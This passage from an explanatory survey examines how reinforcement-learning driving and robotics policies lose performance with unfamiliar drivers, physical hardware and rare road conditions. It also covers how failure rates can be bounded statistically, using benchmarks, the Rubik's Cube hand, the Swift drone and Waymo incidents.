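- *Replayed* cars repeat their recorded movements whatever happens around them.

The score for one scenario is

(1 − C) · (1 − F) · G · (0.2 × comfort + 0.5 × lane alignment + 0.3 × lane centring).

C is 1 if the car causes a collision, F is 1 if it leaves the road, and G is 1 if it reaches its destination; otherwise each is 0. A single failure on any of these reduces the score to zero. The three driving-quality measures range from 0 to 1, so a car that always arrives safely still loses points for jerky driving. The researchers average the scores and multiply by 100.

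### Results in the eight kinds of traffic

The main learned planner is the self-play policy with the simple reward. Distelzweig and colleagues trained it for 10¹¹ agent steps, or about 317 years of driving, which took 20 hours on eight graphics processors. The table compares its results in the interactive scenarios with those of PDM, a rule-based planner that cannot change lanes. PDM generates 15 ways of following the lane at different speeds, checks each for collisions over the next four seconds and carries out the best.

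| Traffic | Self-play policy: score | At-fault collisions | Arrivals | PDM: score | At-fault collisions | Arrivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 59.5 | 0.5% | 96.9% | 29.1 | 0.9% | 30.6% |
| Aggressive | 58.4 | 0.9% | 96.2% | 34.0 | 0.6% | 35.2% |
| Normal | 54.1 | 3.4% | 88.8% | 29.6 | 0.7% | 30.4% |
| Mixed | 51.5 | 3.1% | 86.8% | 24.6 | 1.1% | 25.4% |
| SMART | 48.5 | 4.6% | 81.5% | 30.4 | 1.0% | 31.3% |
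| IDM | 46.7 | 4.0% | 80.2% | 24.0 | 1.7% | 24.8% |
| Cautious | 44.3 | 5.9% | 76.0% | 16.5 | 1.0% | 17.2% |
| Replayed | 38.8 | 21.2% | 63.7% | 20.6 | 3.1% | 21.2% |

The researchers also tested versions of the policy saved at different points in training. At-fault collisions stayed near zero in self-play traffic but were about ten times as frequent in IDM traffic, where they did not fall steadily with more training. The gap was even larger for a policy with a more complex reward that included comfort and lane keeping. Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that self-play policies with standard rewards overfit to the drivers they train with, and that more training steps alone do not solve this.

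Training on more scenes seems to help. Cornelisse and colleagues also tested with IDM traffic, and their policies trained on 10,000 or more scenes caused collisions in only 3% to 4% of episodes. That is close to the 4.0% in BehaviorBench, although the test scenes differ. Training on varied streets may be enough to prevent most collisions with unfamiliar drivers, but preventing the rest may require training with varied drivers too.

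### How much of the drop comes from harder traffic

A lower score in IDM traffic could be due to overfitting, or IDM traffic may be harder to drive in. Comparing results for the other planners helps check whether it is harder.

| Planner | Score in self-play traffic → IDM traffic | Relative drop | At-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 20.5 → 15.1 | 27% | 1.5% → 1.7% |
| PDM | 29.1 → 24.0 | 17% | 0.9% → 1.7% |
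| SMART | 33.3 → 27.7 | 17% | 3.5% → 14.3% |
| Self-play policy | 59.5 → 46.7 | 22% | 0.5% → 4.0% |

Every planner scored lower in IDM traffic, even the IDM planner, which was surrounded by cars that follow the same rules. The self-play policy lost more points than the two rule-based planners, but it started from a higher score, and its percentage drop was between theirs. The scores are therefore weak evidence of overfitting.

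One likely reason for the difference in difficulty is that the simulator removes a vehicle once it reaches its destination. Self-play cars get there quickly and leave the road clear, while IDM cars cannot change lanes and may block it.

Over the 1,000 scenarios, the self-play policy's arrival rate was 16.7 percentage points lower in IDM traffic, but at-fault collisions and leaving the road account for only 3.7 of those points. In the remaining cases, the policy presumably ran out of time or another car hit it. PDM's arrivals fell by a similar proportion, 19% compared with 17%, so blocked roads could explain much of the remaining drop.

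The collision data support the researchers' interpretation better. The self-play policy caused 5 collisions in self-play traffic and 40 in IDM traffic, a difference far too large to be chance. PDM's increase from 9 to 17 collisions could be chance, and the IDM planner's rate hardly changed. Most of the 40 collisions were probably avoidable, since the rule-based planners seldom crashed in the same scenarios. But those planners also drive cautiously. They reached their destinations in at most a quarter of the scenarios, so they entered fewer situations where they could crash.

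SMART learned from recorded human driving, not from self-play, yet its at-fault collision rate rose by 10.8 percentage points, three times the self-play policy's increase, and reached 15.3% in cautious traffic. Dependence on familiar traffic is evidently not unique to self-play, and may affect any learned policy whose training included few slow, hesitant drivers.

The aggressive traffic is also unfamiliar because a separately trained network controls it, but the self-play policy did almost as well there as among copies of itself. Aggressive cars give little weight to comfort and collisions, so they probably resemble cars trained with the simple reward. The policy had much more trouble with cautious cars. Its performance seems to depend more on how much the traffic differs from the training traffic than on how dangerous the traffic is.

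To separate the two explanations properly, researchers would need a policy trained in IDM traffic and tested in both kinds of traffic. Witty and colleagues ran a comparable test in *Amidar* by training separate agents on the altered boards. BehaviorBench's results do not include such a policy.

### Replayed traffic cannot react

The worst result, at-fault collisions in 21.2% of scenarios, comes from replayed traffic. When the policy pulls into a gap that would be safe if the car behind slowed slightly, a human driver would probably slow down, but a replayed car continues as if the policy were not there. The recorded driver was reacting to the original car, which may have been somewhere else at that moment.

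The rule for assigning fault excludes some of these cases. A car is at fault if it runs into a stationary vehicle or one ahead of it, but not if another vehicle hits it from behind while it keeps to its lane. It is still at fault if it was changing lanes when hit, and pulling into a gap often involves changing lanes.

The 21.2% figure therefore measures how much the policy relies on other drivers to make room, not how often it would crash among human drivers. PDM caused collisions in only 3.1% of the same scenarios because it seldom enters a space that another car might need.

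SMART traffic resembles human traffic more closely. On a standard measure of realism, it scores 0.74, compared with 0.80 for the recordings, 0.67 for IDM and 0.64 for self-play. The self-play policy caused collisions in 4.6% of the interactive scenarios in SMART traffic. The rate in human traffic might be closer to this than to 0.5% or 21.2%, but SMART cars sometimes drive off the road, and they may also differ from human drivers in other ways that affect the collision rate.

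### What a high score on nuPlan Val14 measures

Many driving papers report results on Val14, a set of 1,118 scenarios from nuPlan. It has two versions, one with replayed traffic and one in which IDM controls most of the vehicles. The table gives scores out of 100 from *DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from the car maker Xiaomi EV.

| Planner | Replayed traffic | IDM traffic |
|---|---|---|
| IDM | 75.6 | 77.3 |
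| PDM | 92.8 | 92.1 |
| PLUTO (imitates people) | 89.0 | 80.0 |
| Diffusion Planner (imitates people) | 89.9 | 82.8 |
| GIGAFLOW | not reported | 93.8 |
| DriveRL (DriveZero's reinforcement learning policy) | 95.2 | 94.3 |

The PDM planner follows the lane and checks for collisions, which is enough to score about 92 on Val14 and leaves little room for a better planner to stand out. PDM reached its destination in only a quarter of BehaviorBench's interactive scenarios with IDM traffic. Distelzweig and colleagues measured a drop in its score from 92.1 on Val14 to 41.7 on InterPlan, which has 80 hand-designed scenarios on nuPlan maps. Their self-play policy scored 67.2 on Val14 and 42.1 on InterPlan, so PDM's 25-point lead disappeared when the scenarios required negotiating with other drivers.

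The Val14 score also omits some important mistakes, such as running red lights, so a safer policy can rank lower. In a separate experiment, *DriveZero* added a training objective for obeying red lights. Violations in scenes where the human driver had complied fell from 3.9% to 2.0%, but the Val14 score in IDM traffic also fell, from 93.2 to 91.4.

For traffic in particular, a high score may measure nominal performance. DriveRL trained on an equal mixture of scenes with replayed and IDM traffic, the two kinds that Val14 uses, so its scores are evidence that it copes with new scenes but not that it copes with new drivers. GIGAFLOW's 93.8 is better evidence of coping with new drivers because its policy trained only with copies of itself. The two imitating planners lost 7 to 9 points when IDM replaced the replayed traffic, which is consistent with SMART's trouble with IDM cars.

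### Training with more varied drivers

If the cause is a lack of variety among the other drivers, the natural remedy is to add variety. Reward conditioning adds it within self-play by giving each car its own priorities. Distelzweig and colleagues consider this highly effective, citing GIGAFLOW, but note that it requires ten days of training and a search for suitable ranges of reward weights. Their main comparison does not include a reward-conditioned planner, so it does not measure how much conditioning would reduce the gap.

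Reward conditioning can lower performance when policies get less training. Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies*, trained several policies for 1.5 billion steps, or just under five years of driving. Their reward-conditioned policy, trained with only three varying weights, succeeded in 94.7% of new Waymo scenes, compared with 99.3% for ordinary self-play. It also did worse on two other datasets. A reward-conditioned network has to learn many driving styles, and 1.5 billion steps may not be enough to learn them all.

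Marvi and colleagues propose a more selective kind of variety. In each episode, half of the cars are "probing" cars, which receive extra reward for making the policy uncertain in its three nearest neighbours. The rest receive only the ordinary reward. The method works as follows:

1. The network processes each car's observation five times, with a different random part of it switched off each time.
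2. The uncertainty U is the spread of the five estimates of future reward, plus a measure of how much the five sets of action probabilities disagree.
3. A probing car's extra reward at time t is the average of U(t) − U(t − 1) over its three nearest neighbours.

The reward depends on the *change* in uncertainty because otherwise a probing car could earn it by staying near a car that was already in a confusing situation. As the other cars learn to handle one trick, it stops earning the reward, and the probing cars have to find another. Probing starts only after the first 750 million steps, so that all the cars learn to drive first. In the test, every car uses the ordinary role.

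| Test scenes | Other cars in the test | Ordinary self-play | Uncertainty-driven self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Copies of the policy | 99.3% | 99.4% |
| nuPlan Val14 | Replayed | 98.0% | 99.1% |
| Argoverse 2 | Replayed | 78.0% | 82.4% |

These figures are success rates, defined as arriving without a collision, so the Val14 row is not comparable with nuPlan's own score. They are also hard to reconcile with the collision rates that Marvi and colleagues report, because a policy that collides in 9.5% of Val14 episodes cannot arrive without a collision in 99.1% of the same episodes. The two figures must be calculated differently. Collision rates with replayed traffic were almost the same for both methods (9.5% and 9.6% on Val14, 9.8% and 9.7% on Argoverse 2), so the gain came from reaching the destination more often. Nobody tested the policy with unfamiliar drivers who react.

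The uncertainty measure may also be useful as a warning of failure. When the researchers sorted cars by uncertainty, the most uncertain tenth failed in 15% of cases and the least uncertain tenth in 1%. The *Amidar* agent's value estimates, by contrast, did not predict failure. But all the cars in the driving test were copies of the policy, and a warning would matter most in unfamiliar traffic.

DriveRL's training uses hand-designed variation in traffic. Some cars repeat recorded movements, some follow IDM, and a car ahead may brake suddenly at up to 10 metres per second squared. *DriveZero* also tests self-play, in which the policy controls up to ten of the other vehicles as well. The average score over six nuPlan tests was 93.1 with self-play and 93.0 without it, and three other self-play versions scored between 92.2 and 92.4. *DriveZero* attributes the lack of improvement to the benchmark,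 whose IDM traffic does not reward natural interaction. This is plausible, but the self-play versions also ran a quarter as many simulated worlds at once and trained for twice as many updates, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the traffic.

Some evidence suggests that habits learned in ordinary self-play are not always brittle. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) tested its self-play method, NOMAD, with replayed traffic and in "cross-play", where policies from separate training runs drive together. It reports that NOMAD's gains persisted in both tests. Cross-play would expose conventions like the two in the junction example, but not a habit that every run of the method acquires.

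### Correcting the policy's mistakes

Other remedies don't change the training traffic. Distelzweig and colleagues combined PDM with their self-play policy. PDM drives as long as at least one of its 15 proposals is acceptable. If every proposal would cause a collision, leave the road or make no progress, the combined planner simulates each of the self-play policy's eight most likely actions for one second, assuming that other vehicles keep their current speed, and carries out the one with the best score.

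| Traffic | At-fault collisions: self-play policy → hybrid | Arrivals: self-play policy → hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.5% → 0.9% | 96.9% → 84.9% |
| IDM | 4.0% → 0.5% | 80.2% → 66.7% |
| Cautious | 5.9% → 1.7% | 76.0% → 67.2% |
| Replayed | 21.2% → 14.6% | 63.7% → 57.3% |

The hybrid eliminated most of the extra collisions in IDM traffic but arrived less often. Its total score was higher than the self-play policy's in seven of the eight kinds of traffic, partly because it drove more smoothly and kept to its lane better. It also had an advantage in this comparison because it chose among the eight actions using the benchmark's scoring formula.

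In *CounterPlay*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026) focus on scenarios where a self-play policy still fails. They report that most of these failures are timeouts, in which the car keeps giving way or remains stuck. Their method returns to an earlier moment in a failed episode and lets the same reward-conditioned policy try again in up to five styles, from cautious to aggressive. It keeps a successful attempt only if it causes no new or earlier accident for any other vehicle and succeeds again with different random choices. The policy then learns to produce the successful behaviour in its normal style.

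This extra training used 1 billion steps, 1% of the original amount, and Wei and colleagues report the best scores so far in all eight kinds of BehaviorBench traffic. All of it took place among self-play cars, so the policy could learn some of the skills it lacked in unfamiliar traffic by practising in familiar traffic, though repeating ordinary episodes was apparently an inefficient way to learn them.

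### Comparison with the Pong agent

The PPO agent that lost at *Pong* when its opponent stopped moving had a similar problem. In both cases, the other players behaved regularly in training, and the policy came to rely on that. Both policies performed almost perfectly under nominal conditions, which hid this dependence until someone changed the other players' behaviour. The motionless paddle in *Pong* and the cautious cars in traffic also caused more trouble than one might expect from passive behaviour.

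The evidence for a shortcut is stronger in *Pong*, because the changed game was easier, whereas every planner scored lower in IDM traffic than in self-play traffic, so IDM traffic may just be harder. The *Pong* agent used the opponent's paddle to locate the ball, but it could have watched the ball instead. A driving policy has to track the other cars, because whether a gap is safe depends on what they do next. It has to learn how different drivers respond, which is harder than learning to ignore a misleading cue.

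The *Pong* agent lost 85% of its lead over random play, while the driving policy lost 22% of its score in IDM traffic and still arrived three times as often as PDM. The *Pong* agent had trained against one fixed opponent on one unchanging screen, whereas the driving policy had trained on many streets with constantly changing versions of itself.

Air hockey is an intermediate case. Orsula (2024), in *Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to control a simulated robot arm with seven joints. One agent trained only against a standard opponent and beat it by an average of 14.5 goals to 0.1, but lost by 14.3 to 0.7 against an agent trained by self-play. The self-play agent beat the standard opponent by a smaller margin, 6.1 to 0.2.

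Orsula's version of self-play used a pool of up to 25 opponents, including earlier agents with aggressive, defensive and balanced styles, which is more varied than driving against copies of the current policy. However, the result has the same weakness as the IDM comparison, because the self-play agent may simply have been a stronger opponent. The standard opponent was also in its initial training pool, so the matches do not show how the self-play agent would cope with a player unlike any in training.

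Someone who knew only the *Pong* results could have predicted that a policy trained with one kind of driver would cause more collisions among other kinds. They would probably have overestimated the effect, and could not have predicted that the policy would do well in aggressive traffic. One correct prediction also does not establish that *Pong* is a useful test for choosing a training method. IMPALA lost only 10% of its lead in the same *Pong* test, so if *Pong* results carry over, a driving policy trained with IMPALA should cope better with unfamiliar traffic than one trained with PPO. BehaviorBench does not test this prediction because its results include no policy trained with IMPALA.

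## Evidence from physical robots and public roads

The driving policies and air hockey agents described so far ran in simulators. A physical machine has imperfect sensors and motors, so moving a policy out of the simulator changes its observations, actions and the dynamics all at once, even when the task stays the same. The move also makes the task more complex by adding information the policy can't observe, such as the grip of a particular rubber fingertip. Researchers call the resulting loss of performance the *simulation-to-reality gap*.

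### A robot hand trained on many simulators

Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, trained policies for a five-fingered robot hand entirely in simulation. The easier task was to turn a block to a series of requested orientations, and the harder one was to solve a Rubik's Cube. For the cube, an ordinary program worked out which faces to turn, so the policy only had to carry out the moves.

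The researchers compared two kinds of domain randomisation. In one, they set the range of each simulated property by hand. In the other, automatic domain randomisation (ADR), training starts with a single version of the simulator, and an algorithm widens the ranges whenever the policy does well enough. By the end of ADR training, gravity varied between 6 and 14 m/s², and the cube's size and mass also varied.

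The table gives the average number of block orientations the hand reached before it dropped the block, ran out of time or got to the maximum of 50. Each policy had 500 trials in the simulator and 10 on the robot.

| Training | Simulator | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges set by hand, 13.8 days | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| ADR, 0.6 days | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| ADR, 4.4 days | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| ADR, 13.8 days | 40.5 | 13.3 |
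| ADR, longer and with more computation | 45.0 | 16.0 |
| ADR, the longest run | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The two policies that trained for 13.8 days differed only in their training environments. They did about equally well in the simulator, but the ADR policy scored five times as high as the other on the robot. This is strong evidence that training in diverse environments helps a policy transfer from simulation to hardware.

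The simulator scores also show that a simulated test can be misleading when a policy has trained on the test conditions. The test used the researchers' hand-set ranges, so it measured nominal performance for the policy trained on them, and that policy lost 94% of its score on the robot. The conditions were new to the five ADR policies, and their simulator scores ranked them in the same order as their robot scores.

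A policy can also fail because the robot changes. Akkaya and colleagues retested the same policy network from an earlier project after modifying the robot hand and its surroundings, and its average fell from 18.8 orientations to 4.0.

The Rubik's Cube was harder. A thorough scramble takes 43 steps to undo, made up of 26 face turns and 17 flips of the whole cube. The best policy averaged 26.8 steps, completed half the sequence in six of its ten trials and finished it in two. In these trials, sensors inside the cube measured the angles of its faces. When a vision network estimated the angles from camera images instead, the average fell to 12.8 steps and the hand never finished the sequence.

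After two weeks of ADR training, the policy for the cube averaged 3.8 steps, compared with 13.3 orientations for the block. These counts measure different things, so they do not show exactly how much the harder task reduced performance. The comparison also mixes the effects of task complexity and training diversity. ADR adds variety only when the policy succeeds, so a policy that learns a hard task slowly gets less varied training in the same amount of time.

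### Gloves, blankets and broken joints

Akkaya and colleagues also disturbed the hand while it worked on the cube. They put a rubber glove on it, tied fingers together, covered it with a blanket and poked the cube with a pen and a toy giraffe. The policy had not trained with any of these disturbances but could still turn and flip the cube. OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019), the company's summary of the project, says the hand performed below its best under these conditions. The researchers did not measure how much performance dropped, so these demonstrations do not give a robustness gap.

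The researchers measured the effect of disturbances in the simulator, over 10,000 trials. The policy has a memory, and it flipped the cube faster as a trial went on, with the time per flip falling from about 5.6 seconds to about 4. When the researchers disabled a random joint in the middle of a trial, failures jumped and then gradually became rarer. The policy never did quite as well as in trials where the joint had been broken from the start, and it always did worse with a broken joint than with an intact hand.

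The memory evidently held information about the particular simulator the policy was in. A separate small network could predict from it whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. These predictions were close to chance at the start of a trial but more than 80% accurate later. Ghosh and colleagues had argued that a policy facing an unfamiliar environment should adapt during the episode, and this policy learned to do so without explicit instruction. Adapting takes time, however, and the hand was most likely to drop the cube in the first few moves.

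### A racing drone trained on a corrected simulator

Researchers can measure how a simulator differs from reality and correct it, instead of varying it widely. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) did this in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* for Swift, a system that flies a small racing drone through a course of seven gates. A vision system estimates the drone's position, and a policy trained with PPO chooses its thrust and rotation rates.

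The first round of training took 50 minutes. The researchers then flew the drone around the real course for about 50 seconds in total and recorded how far the vision system's estimates were from the drone's true position and how far the drone's accelerations were from the simulator's predictions. They added models of both errors to the simulator and trained the policy further.

Swift raced three human champions, who had a week to practise on the same course. It won 15 of 25 races and set the fastest time. Four of its ten losses followed a collision with the opponent, four followed a collision with a gate, and in the other two it was slower.

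The policy does not observe its opponent. It flies as fast as it can whether it is ahead or behind, so it cannot slow down to protect a lead or move aside to avoid a crash. The self-play driving policies, by contrast, trained with other drivers.

Kaufmann and colleagues used simulation to test how much the corrections helped. They compared Swift with an uncorrected policy, a policy trained with domain randomisation and a planner that follows a precomputed fastest path. All four finished the course under ideal conditions, and the planner was the fastest. When the researchers added either realistic aerodynamics or realistic errors in the position estimates, none of the three alternatives completed a lap, while Swift slowed only slightly. Part of Swift's advantage came from the real flight data, which the others lacked. Giving them the same model of observation errors improved their results,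 but only Swift finished reliably.

Randomisation helped the robot hand but failed for the drone. One likely reason is that the hand can often undo a mistake. It sometimes turned the wrong face of the cube, turned it back and carried on. A drone flying close to its physical limits has little room for error, and a crash usually ends the race. The ranges also matter, since randomisation with manually chosen ranges failed on the robot hand.

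The races show that a policy can keep its performance when it moves from a simulator to a physical drone. They do not test it on a new course, since the researchers had fitted the corrections to the course used in the races. The researchers warn that Swift can fail if a change in lighting alters how the course looks, which human pilots can handle. Human pilots can also keep flying after a crash if the drone still works, but Swift was not trained to recover from one.

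### Which differences matter in air hockey

*A Retrospective on the Robot Air Hockey Challenge* (Liu, Günster and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 competition whose organisers tried to find out which differences between simulator and reality harm performance most. Teams developed their programs in an idealised simulator of a robot arm. The organisers tested these programs in a second simulator with four added faults: an inaccurate model of the arm, noise in the observations, air currents that disturbed the puck, and moments when the system lost track of the puck.

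To separate the effects, the organisers added one fault at a time to the ideal simulator. The inaccurate arm model made little difference, because a feedback controller kept correcting the arm's position. Noise also had a limited effect, since most teams filtered their observations. Air currents and lost tracking did the most harm. A few programs scored slightly higher with a single fault. Liu and colleagues suspect that the air currents sometimes pushed the puck to places where those programs played better.

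The organisers then ran the top three teams' programs on real robots. All three teams did considerably worse than in simulation, even though the second simulator was built to imitate real faults. The real system had a delay of about 40 milliseconds between observation and movement, and the programs made a decision every 20 milliseconds, so each movement was about two decisions out of date. Movements that were safe in the simulator could be unsafe on the robots, and the organisers had to add a safety layer and adjust the programs by hand.

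Liu and colleagues still managed to record two complete games. They write that their modified simulator closely predicts performance on the real robots, but three teams and two games can support at most a prediction of which programs will do best.

The winning program relied mainly on classical control and used learning for narrower jobs such as predicting the puck's path. Orsula's agent, which learned the whole game by self-play, came second in the tournament. Another team controlled the arm with several PPO policies and almost matched the winner at hitting (a 52% success rate, compared with 55%) and defending (79%, compared with 85%). It did much worse than the winner at moving the puck into a good position (69%, compared with 90%).

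### Reinforcement learning in deployed cars

Few companies say how they train the cars they operate, but Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the software in its driverless taxis. Waymo trains its driving model by reinforcement learning in a simulator, where a second model, the "Critic", grades the driving. The company first trains models that are too large to run in a car, then trains smaller ones to reproduce their behaviour. It also looks for poor driving in records from the road, generates better alternatives and adds them to the training data.

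Reinforcement learning is one part of Waymo's driving software, which also uses maps and a separate program in the car that checks each planned path before the car follows it. Waymo does not say how well the car would drive without reinforcement learning.

*Are robotaxis finally here?* (Domonoske, 2026) reports a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an independent American group, which found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. The comparison included very bad drivers, so a careful driver would be a harder standard to beat. Waymo's own figures, presented in *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026), cover more than 170 million miles without a human driver and show reductions of between 82% and 92% for three kinds of serious crash.

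These rates describe the whole system and cannot be credited to one learned policy. Suppose a policy proposes a dangerous path once every 10,000 km and the checking program stops 99% of such paths. The car then follows a dangerous path once every million km. A policy that proposes dangerous paths ten times as often, with a checker that misses only one in 1,000, gives the same rate. The company can also lower the rate without making the policy more robust by suspending service in conditions the cars handle badly.

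### Roadworks, floods and police cars

A fleet of driverless cars can have a low average crash rate and still fail repeatedly in particular conditions. Waymo's driverless taxis began using California's freeways in November 2025. The company stopped freeway rides in May 2026 after cars drove into closed construction zones. It recalled the software in June and returned to the freeways in July (Engadget, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, 2026). The recall report described more than a dozen such incidents (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, 2026).

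The problem recurred on 5 November 2026, when three Waymo cars entered a construction zone. The next day, another tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. Five days later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, and Waymo suspended freeway rides in its other markets too (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo says the construction zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions.

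Waymo also issued a recall in December 2025 after its cars passed school buses that had stopped with their lights flashing, and it paused service in two states because cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

A closed lane changes the layout, a police car that blocks traffic is an unusual road user, and standing water changes the dynamics, all of which are familiar kinds of perturbation. Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling in the same period, according to an analysis in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). The crash rate can fall despite failures in these situations because they make up a small share of all driving, and entering a closed lane does not always cause a crash.

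The failures and the low crash rates are both results of the whole system. A failure could come from the vision system, an outdated map, the learned policy or the program that checks the policy's plans. The failures are therefore weak evidence about reinforcement learning itself, but they are good evidence that a system with a strong average record can still be fragile in known and fairly common conditions.

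### What a failure-free distance proves

Suppose a car drives n km without a failure. If failures occur independently at a constant rate of λ per km, the probability of such a run is

P(no failures in n km) = e^(−λn).

This probability is 5% when λ = ln(20)/n, or about 3/n. At any higher rate, a run this long without a failure would be even less likely, so 3/n is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. Showing that a car fails less than once per million km therefore takes 3 million km without a failure. If one failure occurs, the required distance rises to about 4.7 million km.

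TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait* quotes Tesla's claim that its taxi service has driven 380,000 miles without human supervision and with "zero notable incidents". If the claim is accurate, the upper bound on the incident rate is one notable incident per 127,000 miles. The true rate could be far lower, but 380,000 miles is too short a distance to show that. The bound also depends on what Tesla counts as notable.

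Rarer events take much longer to test for. For an event that happens once in 100 million miles, which is roughly how often someone dies on American roads, the test would need 300 million miles without a death. A fleet of 1,000 cars running day and night at 50 km/h would take about 13 months. A safe car may also fail the test by bad luck. If its true rate is half the permitted one, it has only a 22% chance of passing. Strictly speaking, the count starts again whenever the company changes the software.

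The bound applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. If a car meets a road closure once every 10,000 km, then 3 million km include about 300 closures. Handling all of them correctly shows only that the car fails at fewer than 1% of closures. In a city with a closure every 100 km, a car that fails at 1% of them would fail once every 10,000 km, which is a hundred times the upper bound from the original test. GIGAFLOW's figure of 3 million km between incidents, measured entirely in self-play, has the same limitation.

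Failures in a fleet are not independent either. The three Waymo cars that entered the construction zone in November ran the same company's software and met the same closure. Many cars passing the same closure provide much less information than one car passing that many different closures.

### Making rare events more frequent

Most kilometres are uneventful, so testers try to spend more of the test on dangerous situations, and the simplest way is to stage them. On a test track, 300 road closures could provide as much evidence about closures as the 3 million km in the example above, provided they vary as much as real ones. If the staged closures all use the same cones and signs, a car can pass every one and still fail at a closure on a public road.

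In a simulator, testers can also estimate an overall failure rate with *importance sampling*. They make a dangerous event more common than in reality, then compensate by giving each resulting failure a smaller weight, p/q, where p is the event's real probability and q is its probability in the test.

Suppose another driver refuses to make room in one merge out of 10,000, and the car crashes in a tenth of those cases and in no others. The true rate is one crash per 100,000 merges. Simulating a million ordinary merges would produce about 10 crashes, so the estimate would typically be off by about 30%. If the other driver instead refuses in half of the simulated merges, 2,000 merges produce about 100 crashes. Each has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, so the estimated rate is

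100 × 0.0002 / 2,000 = 0.00001,

or one per 100,000 merges. The typical error is now about 10%, with 500 times fewer simulations.

The method needs an accurate value for p. If drivers actually refuse in one merge out of 1,000, the true crash rate is ten times the estimate. The method also needs simulated drivers who react as real ones do, and the driving simulators differed from one another in how their drivers react. It cannot measure the risk from hazards that the testers left out, however common they are on the road.

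Testers can also use an algorithm to search for situations where the car fails, as Wang and Liu did with onions in a kitchen, but this does not measure how often those situations occur. Waymo uses its simulator to vary weather, time of day and the behaviour of other road users, and its Critic identifies problematic driving in the records. But the company writes that no amount of simulation can reproduce the range of situations its cars meet when they drive on their own.
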